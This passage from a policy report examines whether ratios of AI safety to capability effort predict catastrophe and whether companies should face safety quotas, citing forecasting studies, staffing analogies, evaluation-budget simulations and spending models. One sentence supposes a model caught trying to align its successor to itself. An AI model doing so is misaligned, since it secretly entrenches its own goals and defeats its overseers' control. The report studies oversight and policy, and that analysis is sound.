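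The concerned group learned more from the apparent results of safety work, such as a solution to alignment or a change of mind among respected alignment researchers. This fits the criticism that effort matters less than its results, but the comparison isn't fair because none of the 37 questions was about safety effort.

A hypothetical question gives a rough idea of how well an effort indicator might have done. Suppose a concerned participant sees a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 30 percent chance that safety researchers will make up a tenth of research staff by 2030. If reaching that share would lower the participant's forecast of catastrophe to 15 percent, the question has about 0.7 percent of the maximum value, close to the figure for a fall in AI investment.

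Another participant might take the same growth in safety staff as a sign that companies had seen something frightening, and raise the forecast to 25 percent. The question would then be worth 0.65 percent, almost as much. A high value of information therefore doesn't show that people agree on whether a rise in an indicator means more or less risk. They would need to agree on that before using a low ratio as a warning.

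### A question about investment and safety together

A companion study by the same institute, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), did include a question about an imbalance. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions and surveyed separate groups of experts and superforecasters on some of them.

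One question, titled "High AI investment, low safety indicators", describes a world in 2070 where spending on compute is high, experts agree that AI systems are very difficult to align, and politicians pay too little attention to AI safety. Among the experts, it ranked second of 13 questions for value of information, with an average of 10.2 percent of the maximum. They thought such a future would make extinction 4.2 times as likely, the largest increase for any question they answered. Multiplying their average forecast of 16.8 percent by 4.2 would give a chance of about 70 percent.

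The question had less value for the superforecasters, at 0.54 percent of the maximum, and ranked eighth of 15. They thought such a future would make extinction 1.3 times as likely, raising their average forecast from 0.25 percent to about 0.33 percent.

These rankings aren't very stable. Only five experts answered the question, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that one extreme answer can dominate the average in such a small group. They also calculated scores that correct for people who give unusually high or low values to everything. On those scores, the question was about average for the experts but came first for the superforecasters, which reverses the conclusion about which group found it more useful.

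The 2070 question also combines several things, so experts might have worried mainly because alignment had turned out to be very difficult, which would be alarming at any level of investment. Another question described heavy government or private spending on AI in a competitive race by 2030. Experts thought that would make extinction only 1.1 times as likely, and superforecasters saw no increase. High spending alone therefore seems to change forecasts little, although different experts answered the two questions and the dates are forty years apart. The 2070 question doesn't mention safety staff or budgets, so the answers support the idea that an imbalance can be alarming but don't test the effort ratio itself.

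Both studies measure what people expect would change their minds, and people may be wrong about that. Concerned participants in the 2023 project often said that particular policies would barely affect their forecasts. Yet six of them lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of the six gave the growing policy response to AI as a reason. They might respond more strongly to a rise in safety effort than a survey would suggest. Even if a survey predicted their reactions accurately, those reactions might not be justified. Rosenberg and colleagues write that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over such long periods.

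### When danger raises safety effort

Even if researchers had good records of both effort and harm, they would have to account for reverse causation, because companies and governments often increase safety effort in response to danger. For example, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* in August 2026 that it was moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work after that year's incidents.

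If an analyst counted all 150 as safety staff, the total would more than double from the 119 that Glass.ai found in March, though reliability and privacy work counts as safety only in the broad sense. Anthropic's staff ratio would then improve just after incidents had given people new reasons to worry. The move may well have reduced the risk from then on. But someone who compared yearly figures would find that years with more safety staff also had more incidents, and might conclude that the staff were useless or even harmful.

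Regulation creates the same problem. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that new AI rules in the United States might reduce risk but could also be a sign that AI had developed in a worrying way. A forecaster could become more worried on hearing of the rules without thinking them harmful. Most participants seem to have taken into account everything that an event would reveal about the world, so their answers don't show what they thought the event would cause.

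A small model shows how misleading the raw data could be. Let $d$ be the logarithm of the danger an AI system would pose without extra safety work, and $s$ the logarithm of safety effort. Suppose

$$\ln h = d - bs \qquad\text{and}\qquad s = rd + e$$

where $h$ is the hazard rate and $b$ is how strongly safety work reduces it. The number $r$ measures how much companies respond to danger, and $e$ covers everything else that affects their safety effort, such as a generous donor. If $d$ and $e$ are unrelated, a researcher who plots the log hazard against the log of safety effort finds a slope of

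$$\frac{r\,\sigma_d^2}{r^2\sigma_d^2+\sigma_e^2} - b$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of $d$ and $e$.

If $b$ and $r$ are both 0.5, and the variances of $d$ and $e$ are 1 and 0.25, the slope is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. A company with 1 percent more safety effort than another then has a hazard about 0.5 percent higher, even though each extra 1 percent of safety effort lowers the hazard by 0.5 percent. If companies didn't respond to danger, $r$ would be zero and the slope would be −0.5, the true effect. If capability effort were the same at every company, the effort ratio would be misleading in the same way.

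To measure the effect of safety effort on risk, researchers need changes in effort that are unrelated to the level of danger. A windfall to a donor may not qualify. Chen suspects that large donors' wealth rises and falls with AI companies, and if so, windfalls will tend to arrive when capability research is also speeding up. A law that required more safety staff at some companies but not at similar ones would be more informative.

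### Nurses and hospital deaths

There is evidence of this kind for another staffing ratio, the number of patients per nurse in hospitals. *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (Aiken, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) linked a survey of 10,184 nurses to the records of 232,342 surgical patients at 168 Pennsylvania hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients and between hospitals, each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7 percent higher odds of dying within 30 days of admission.

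Going from four patients per nurse to eight would therefore raise the odds of death by about 31 percent ($1.07^4 \approx 1.31$). Starting from a 2 percent risk, about the share of patients who died, that would mean roughly six more deaths per thousand patients.

A comparison between hospitals can't fully rule out that well-staffed hospitals also have better surgeons or equipment. *Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality* (Needleman, Buerhaus and colleagues, 2011) avoided much of this problem by comparing patients within one large American hospital, across almost 198,000 admissions. Each shift with staffing well below its target raised a patient's risk of death by about 2 percent. Sicker patients need more nurses, but the hospital set its targets according to patients' needs, so measuring staffing against those targets partly corrected for reverse causation.

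A nurse staffing law in the Australian state of Queensland provided evidence closer to that of an experiment. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 hospitals that had to meet minimum staffing levels with 28 that didn't. After the law took effect, the odds of death fell by 11 percent at the hospitals with minimums and showed no clear change at the others. The government didn't choose the hospitals at random, but the result makes it harder to attribute the whole link between staffing and deaths to better hospitals hiring more nurses.

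Patients per nurse is a useful indicator for several reasons. Deaths are common enough to study, and hospitals can't easily overlook them. Thousands of patients have similar operations, so researchers can compare similar cases. The mechanism is also fairly direct, because a nurse with fewer patients has more time to notice when one of them is getting worse.

A patient-to-nurse ratio compares nurses with the people they protect, while an effort ratio for AI compares people who work on protection with people who build the technology that might do harm. A closer counterpart to patients per nurse would be the number of AI agent actions each human reviewer has to check. That number wouldn't capture every danger either, but it would be easier to connect to a particular failure, such as a reviewer approving a harmful action after looking at it for two seconds.

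### Security spending and data breaches

Evidence from computer security is more mixed. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) studied 2,386 American healthcare organisations. Security investments made before a failure were associated with fewer later failures, and were more effective than investments made in response to one. Outside pressure weakened the benefit, so voluntary investments seemed to work better than forced ones.

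Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, found that having more security technology did not by itself reduce data breaches at American hospitals. The benefit depended on whether a hospital had built the technology into its daily work or adopted it mainly for show. Adopting it for show resembles safetywashing, and a budget would look the same in both cases.

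Neither study tests the share of a budget spent on security, so they are only a partial guide to effort ratios. Breaches are also a worse outcome measure than deaths. A hospital with few security staff may never discover that someone has copied its files, a theft that a better-protected hospital would find and report. Attackers choose their targets too, so an organisation with valuable data may spend more on security and still suffer more attacks. AI companies have both problems, because they have to detect many of their own incidents and their most capable models are the most attractive to steal.

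The timing of effort matters too. If Kwon and Johnson's result carries over, an AI company that hires safety staff before an incident should get more protection than one that hires the same number afterwards, even though their average staffing ratios over several years could be identical. An analyst should therefore measure staffing before the period in which they count incidents, and record why staffing changed.

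### How an evaluation budget could delay a warning

An effort indicator may be more useful if it measures the budget for one protective task instead of safety work in general. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates how budgets for testing AI systems affect the detection of dangerous abilities. In the simulation, a tester wants to know when AI can complete tasks that would take a person $2^{20}$ seconds, or about 12 days. If the tests cost too much, the tester may get the warning late or not at all.

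The simulation starts with data on how often AI systems succeed at tasks of different lengths. In these data, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every seven months, and Bova extends this trend to 2030. A task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to test.

A full evaluation includes tasks ranging from those the system completes 90 percent of the time to those it completes only 10 percent of the time. If the budget is too small, the tester drops the hardest tasks first. When test costs double with task length, Bova's cost formula simplifies to

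$$2^{u'} = f\,2^{u} + (1-f)\,2^{l}$$

where $f$ is the fraction of the full budget available, $2^l$ and $2^u$ are the lengths in seconds of the easiest and hardest tasks in a full evaluation, and $2^{u'}$ is the length of the hardest task that the tester can still afford.

Suppose the tasks in a full evaluation range in length from $2^{17}$ seconds, or about a day and a half, to $2^{23}$ seconds, or 97 days. Half the budget still covers tasks of up to 49 days, one doubling below the full maximum. A tenth covers tasks of up to only 11 days, about three doublings below the maximum, so the evaluation no longer includes any task at the 12-day threshold.

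Whether this delays the warning depends on how the tester interprets the results. One method, which Bova presents as an extension of usual practice, adds up success rates and gives harder tasks more weight. Without the hardest tasks, the total is lower, and a dangerous system can stay below the alarm level. In the simulation, this method works well only with close to the full budget. As the budget shrinks, the warning comes later and is more likely not to come at all before 2030.

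The other method fits a curve to success rates across task lengths and uses it to estimate the system's ability. It can estimate performance on a 12-day task from results on shorter ones, and it detected the threshold at about the right time even with large budget cuts. Two testers with the same budget could therefore provide very different protection, depending on their method. However, the simulation favors this method because the simulated systems succeed according to a curve of the same shape. Real systems may get worse at long tasks in ways that short tasks don't reveal.

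The model also shows why a testing budget has to be compared with the cost of the testing required. If the cost of a test is proportional to task length, and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, the cost of a full evaluation grows about 3.3-fold a year. A budget that covers the whole evaluation today would cover only an eighth of it after 21 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months, which would make the cost grow eightfold a year. A company could then triple its testing budget every year, while its spending on capability research grew more slowly, and still cover a smaller share of the evaluation each year.

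## Should AI companies devote a fixed share to safety?

A ratio that predicts catastrophe poorly could still be a good target. Saving a tenth of one's income is a sound rule for many households, though it doesn't predict which of them will go bankrupt. But there has to be a reason for choosing a tenth, and a safety target also needs a reason for the share it sets.

### Jones's calculation

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates a level of spending using a method from American safety regulators, who value a statistical life at about $10 million. As Platypus Economics explains, if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. By the same reasoning, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United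 States' annual output per person (about $85,000).

How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. Jones assumes that the catastrophe either happens or doesn't at the end of a dangerous period of $T$ years. If society spends a share $s$ of its output on prevention in each of those years, the risk is

$$\delta(s) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha s}, \qquad \alpha = -T\ln(1-\xi)$$

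Here $\delta_0$ is the risk without any spending, and $\varphi$ is the fraction of it that money could ever remove. The effectiveness of spending is $\xi$, the fraction of that removable risk that one full year's output would eliminate. The best share is the one at which the last dollar does as much good in prevention as in ordinary consumption:

$$e^{\alpha s} = \alpha\,\varphi\,\delta_0\,V\,(1-s)^2$$

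$V$ is the value of the life people would have left after the dangerous period, measured in years of present consumption. The factor $(1-s)^2$ reflects Jones's assumption that losing another dollar hurts people more when they have less to live on.

In his main case, $T$ is 10 years, $\delta_0$ is 1 percent, and $\varphi$ and $\xi$ are both 0.5, so $\alpha$ is 6.93. For a 40-year-old American, $10 million is about 180 years of average consumption. Ten years later, three-quarters of that life remains, worth 135 years of consumption, and discounting at about 1 percent a year makes $V$ about 122. The right-hand side is then $4.23(1-s)^2$. Both sides come to about 3 at $s = 0.158$, so the best share is 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, or roughly $4.6 trillion a year for the United States. Spending that share would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

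Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Best share of output per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk without spending: 0.5% / 2% | 8.3% / 23.2% |
| Removable fraction of the risk: 20% / 80% | 5.9% / 20.8% |
| Effectiveness of spending: 20% / 80% | 7.2% / 12.5% |
| Value of a life: $5 million / $15 million | 8.3% / 20.2% |
| Dangerous period: 5 years / 20 years | 16.9% / 10.2% |
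| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Counting a future generation changes the result most, but it amounts to tripling $V$, a larger change than most of the others. The starting risk, the removable fraction and the value of life enter the formula only as a product, so the same percentage change in any of them has the same effect. For example, halving either the starting risk or the value of life gives 8.3 percent.

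What matters, then, is how uncertain each number is, and the starting risk is by far the most uncertain of the three. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the median sceptic ended with a 0.12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe and the median concerned participant with 20 percent. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, the best share is zero for the sceptic and about 46 percent of output for the concerned participant. The break-even risk is about 0.24 percent. (The forecasts run to 2100 and presumably allow for some prevention, so they fit his formula only loosely.)

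Society should spend less than 15.8 percent if prevention works badly, because the money does little good, but also if it works very well, because a smaller amount is enough. If spending a whole year's output on prevention would eliminate less than about 15 percent of the removable risk, the optimal amount under the formula is zero. Better evidence about how well safety research works could therefore raise or lower the target.

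Jones also drew random values for the main assumptions 10 million times, with the starting risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. The best share of output to spend on safety averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the draws and zero in 33 percent. On average, his results strongly support spending heavily, but they depend on how large the risk is and how well spending reduces it, and nobody has measured either.

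*The Economics of p(doom)* estimates what fraction of consumption a benevolent planner would give up every year, forever, to be certain of avoiding the catastrophe. The fraction is at least 10 percent, even with the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But the calculation assumes that the money would buy complete safety, so it shows how much avoiding the catastrophe would be worth, not how much to spend on trying to avoid it.

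Jones has since joined Anthropic, on leave from Stanford University. According to Platypus Economics, he wrote this paper and an earlier one on the same subject before the move.

Jones's result is hard to turn into a quota for companies. One percent of American output is about $290 billion a year. Four companies like Anthropic would spend at most $91 billion a year on research and development at the rate of early 2026, so they would fall far short even if they spent all of it on safety. The spending Jones calculates can also take forms other than research. He compares it with the response to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output, mostly by reducing economic activity, in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. By the same accounting, income lost by delaying a dangerous AI system would count as safety spending. The calculation also doesn't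 determine who should pay. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

### Pledges and proposals

Proposed targets are based on judgement rather than on a calculation like this one, and they are percentages of different things. Gan reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This target covers safety in the broad sense, so a company could meet it largely with work on privacy or bias. Its ratio of safety to capability effort would then be 1 to 2, but little of the safety effort would be aimed at preventing catastrophe.

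OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. People often shorten this to 20 percent of OpenAI's compute, which could be a much larger promise. Suppose a company's compute doubles every year and it gives safety work a fifth of its original compute throughout. Safety work then gets 20 percent of all the company's compute on the first day, 1.25 percent on the last, and about 3.7 percent over the four years.

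Olson reported that the responsible team was closed within a year. The closure alone doesn't show how much compute the team had received, but a yearly statement comparing compute used with compute promised would have.

*How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 proposal from the non-profit AI Futures Project, suggests that the US government require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The ratio of safety to capability research would then be at least 5 to 1, a large reversal of the current balance. The safety floor would start at about 5 percent and rise only after auditors had learned to enforce it.

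The proposed floor starts at a modest 5 percent. In the week Anthropic measured, safety received about 6 percent of its research compute, or perhaps 4 percent of all its compute. The floor might therefore change what Anthropic publishes more than how much compute it gives to safety, because the proposal also requires companies to publish their safety results. Companies could instead donate the compute to safety non-profits.

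In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, responded with the threshold rule that Fist and colleagues summarise. The rule would reward companies for moving resources from the riskiest research into safety or into spreading existing AI. The think tank believes AI could still improve much faster under this rule than it does today.

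A company could comply with a safety quota without doing any more safety research. Suppose it has 60 units of compute in capability research, 6 in safety and 34 in serving customers, and it moves 20 units from capability to customers. The ratio of safety to capability research improves from 1:10 to 1:6.7, though safety still has 6 units. Stopping the dangerous research may well be worth more than adding safety research, but the quota wouldn't measure it.

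### Why fix a share at all?

The practical argument for a minimum share is that safety work is easy to put off. A product launch has a date, while research on controlling next year's models usually doesn't, so a manager who runs short of chips can take some from safety research and not return them all. Publishing the minimum lets outsiders know what the company has committed to. A percentage also grows with the company, unlike a fixed grant. If the company's compute doubles every six months, a 5 percent share doubles safety compute in the same period.

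A minimum safety share that applies to every company protects cautious companies from falling behind rivals that would otherwise devote less to safety. AI Futures Project says a government would find it hard to use a uniform compute rule against a company it dislikes. Corruption would also be easier to catch, since an official's decision to ignore a missed quota is harder to excuse than a biased judgement about risk.

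Gan's model offers some support for choosing a share before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan considers 13 versions of how it might work, and in ten of them it doesn't also speed up capability research. In each of those ten, the best share chosen in advance leaves the probability of catastrophe within 0.28 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve with a constant share. If safety research does speed up capability research, the gap can reach 5.9 points in one of the main cases. In this model, uncertainty about how productive safety research is is therefore a weak objection to a quota, weaker than uncertainty about whether it also speeds up capability research.

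In the model, a constant safety share reduces risk less than one that starts high and falls. A constant share of about 15 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 58 percent. Gan's plan, which starts with more than a third of compute in safety and tapers to 5 percent, lowers it to 51 percent for the same total loss of services to customers, partly because customers lose less while AI models are still relatively weak. A floor that rises from 5 percent to 25 percent follows the opposite schedule, although starting low and raising it may be the only way to work out how to enforce it.

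A minimum share for safety alone also leaves open where the compute comes from. Gan finds that once capability research takes more than about 64 percent of total compute, slowing it sacrifices less than taking compute from customers, whatever use customers could make of extra compute. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, but that includes free users and internal use, so capability research may or may not have exceeded the threshold. AI Futures Project avoids the question by also setting a minimum for customers, so the compute has to come from capability research.

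### Relabelling

A measure tends to become less accurate once people use it as a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *Safetywashing* showed how easily capability gains can be mistaken for safety gains, and a quota would give companies an incentive to count capability research as safety research.

The first problem with a fixed share would be mixed work, which Anthropic left out of its 6 percent. Suppose a company's research compute is 6 percent clearly safety, 15 percent mixed and 79 percent clearly capability. It can honestly report a safety share of 6 percent today. If a government then introduced a 20 percent floor, the company could count the mixed work as safety and honestly report 21 percent without reallocating any compute.

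AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results and nearly all the code from their safety compute, instead of judging each project. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. The solution is clever because it is much easier for an auditor to check whether a company has published its work than to decide what the work is for.

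But requiring publication might lead researchers to keep the company's best models and methods out of their safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to the systems that matter. The proposal lets auditors approve exceptions, for example for code that would reveal a model's design. Publication also doesn't guarantee that research is useful. A company that resents the quota could use up the required chip-hours on huge, uninformative experiments that neither help its rivals nor improve safety.

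Honest safety research would also help capability. In its forecasts, AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 percent of compute devoted to safety advances capability as much as another 5 percent spent directly on capability would. This doubles the effective capability effort from 5 percent to 10 percent.

### Who would do the work?

If four companies each spent as much on research compute as Anthropic, a third of the total would be at least $15.8 billion a year. Glass.ai found 373 safety workers at the four actual companies, so that would be $42 million per worker. Anthropic spends about $13 million a year per employee in total. At that rate, $15.8 billion would support about 1,200 people, so the companies would need about 840 more safety workers. That is more than the 604 FTEs McAleese counted in the whole technical safety field, and a strict deadline would probably lead companies to hire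 many of the new workers away from non-profits and government institutes.

In memos for a 2026 meeting of leaders in existential risk and AI safety, attendees broadly agreed that talent limits AI safety more than funding does. In a survey before the meeting, 58 attendees each chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15 percent chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14 options, while advocacy and policy ranked near the top.

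This is weaker evidence against a quota than it looks. The attendees were a selected group with many views in common, and the survey asked about the resources of people working on existential risk, not about the budgets of AI companies. Some attendees may also have ranked technical research low because it already gets more than the alternatives. Even if talent is scarce, safety research could still use more compute. Researchers outside the companies could use donated chips right away, and AI agents can run many more experiments than the staff could. But people still have to choose the questions and check the answers, which favours a minimum share that rises as the field grows.

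### Enough for what?

The most basic problem with any fixed percentage is that it isn't tied to how safe the result must be. A company could put 25 percent of its compute into safety, fail to find a way of controlling its next model, and still comply fully when it released that model. Another might find a reliable method with 3 percent and still have to use the rest of its quota. In the hazard-rate formula, too, the share alone doesn't determine the hazard.

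AI Futures Project acknowledges this and would prefer to limit risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might cap it at, say, 1 percent a month. Even that is a frightening number. If three companies each ran a risk of 1 percent a month for 18 months, the total would be

$$1-(1-0.03)^{18} \approx 42\%$$

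American aviation rules, by comparison, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A cap would reward precautions that a compute quota does not count, such as withdrawing a model that employees had caught trying to align its successor to itself. It would also take effect when it is most needed, once models are dangerous and can help with alignment. Fixed compute shares gain most of their extra time earlier, while models are still fairly weak.

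But a cap depends on the assessors' estimates, and nobody knows how to measure a 1 percent monthly risk of losing control of AI. Companies would also press the assessors for lower figures. A monthly limit gives companies little reason to fund research that might become useful in five years, which is an advantage of a spending floor. The two rules could be combined, so that the cap limits what a company may do now while the floor makes it fund the research it will need later.

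### Reporting before quotas

A government could instead begin by requiring audited reports of how companies divide their compute and AI labour. Companies don't yet keep the records a quota would require. Even Anthropic's figure of 6 percent is based on what Gan calls "best-effort labels for one week".

The American measures described here would not supply the data either. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for internal controls, independent auditors and oversight by a board committee, but it sets no amount of compute for safety research. Fist and colleagues describe two bills that would require more disclosure. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting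 Act would cover internal models that display, unprompted, the ability to substantially speed up AI research. None of the duties that Fist and colleagues list concerns the share of compute or staff devoted to safety.

They would limit legal mandates to information about how companies manage risk, and let companies choose whether to publish facts about the science of AI. A safety share could reasonably count as information about risk management. Disclosing the share is also less sensitive than disclosing the total, from which rivals could infer how fast a company might be moving.

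A report can handle ambiguity better than a quota can. The company in the earlier example could state that between 6 and 21 percent of its research compute went to safety, depending on how the mixed work is counted, and describe that work. An auditor enforcing a 20 percent floor would have to pick one number. Dean and Larsen expect an audit error of about 6 percent, which would matter little in a published range but could determine whether a company at 19 percent is fined.

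Companies should report AI labour separately, since a single total would have hidden that safety's share of AI-run research at Anthropic was twice its share of all research compute. They should also report how many people reviewed the agents' work, and cover a whole quarter so that they can't choose a flattering week.

Reporting alone would not stop a company from disclosing a share of 1 percent and carrying on as before. Publicity creates some pressure to do better, but it also adds to the temptation to relabel other work as safety, since newspapers would rank companies by the figure. Someone therefore has to check the accounts sceptically. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, up from $10 million now, and checking these reports would be a natural use for some of it.

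The case for starting with reports is strongest if a floor is to follow, because without records from before the rule, nobody could tell whether the floor had increased safety research or only led companies to relabel existing work. AI Futures Project recommends piloting a floor of 5 to 20 percent now. The low end seems the better place to start because, according to the proposal, little would be lost with a floor of about 5 percent even if companies spent all of it on capability research.
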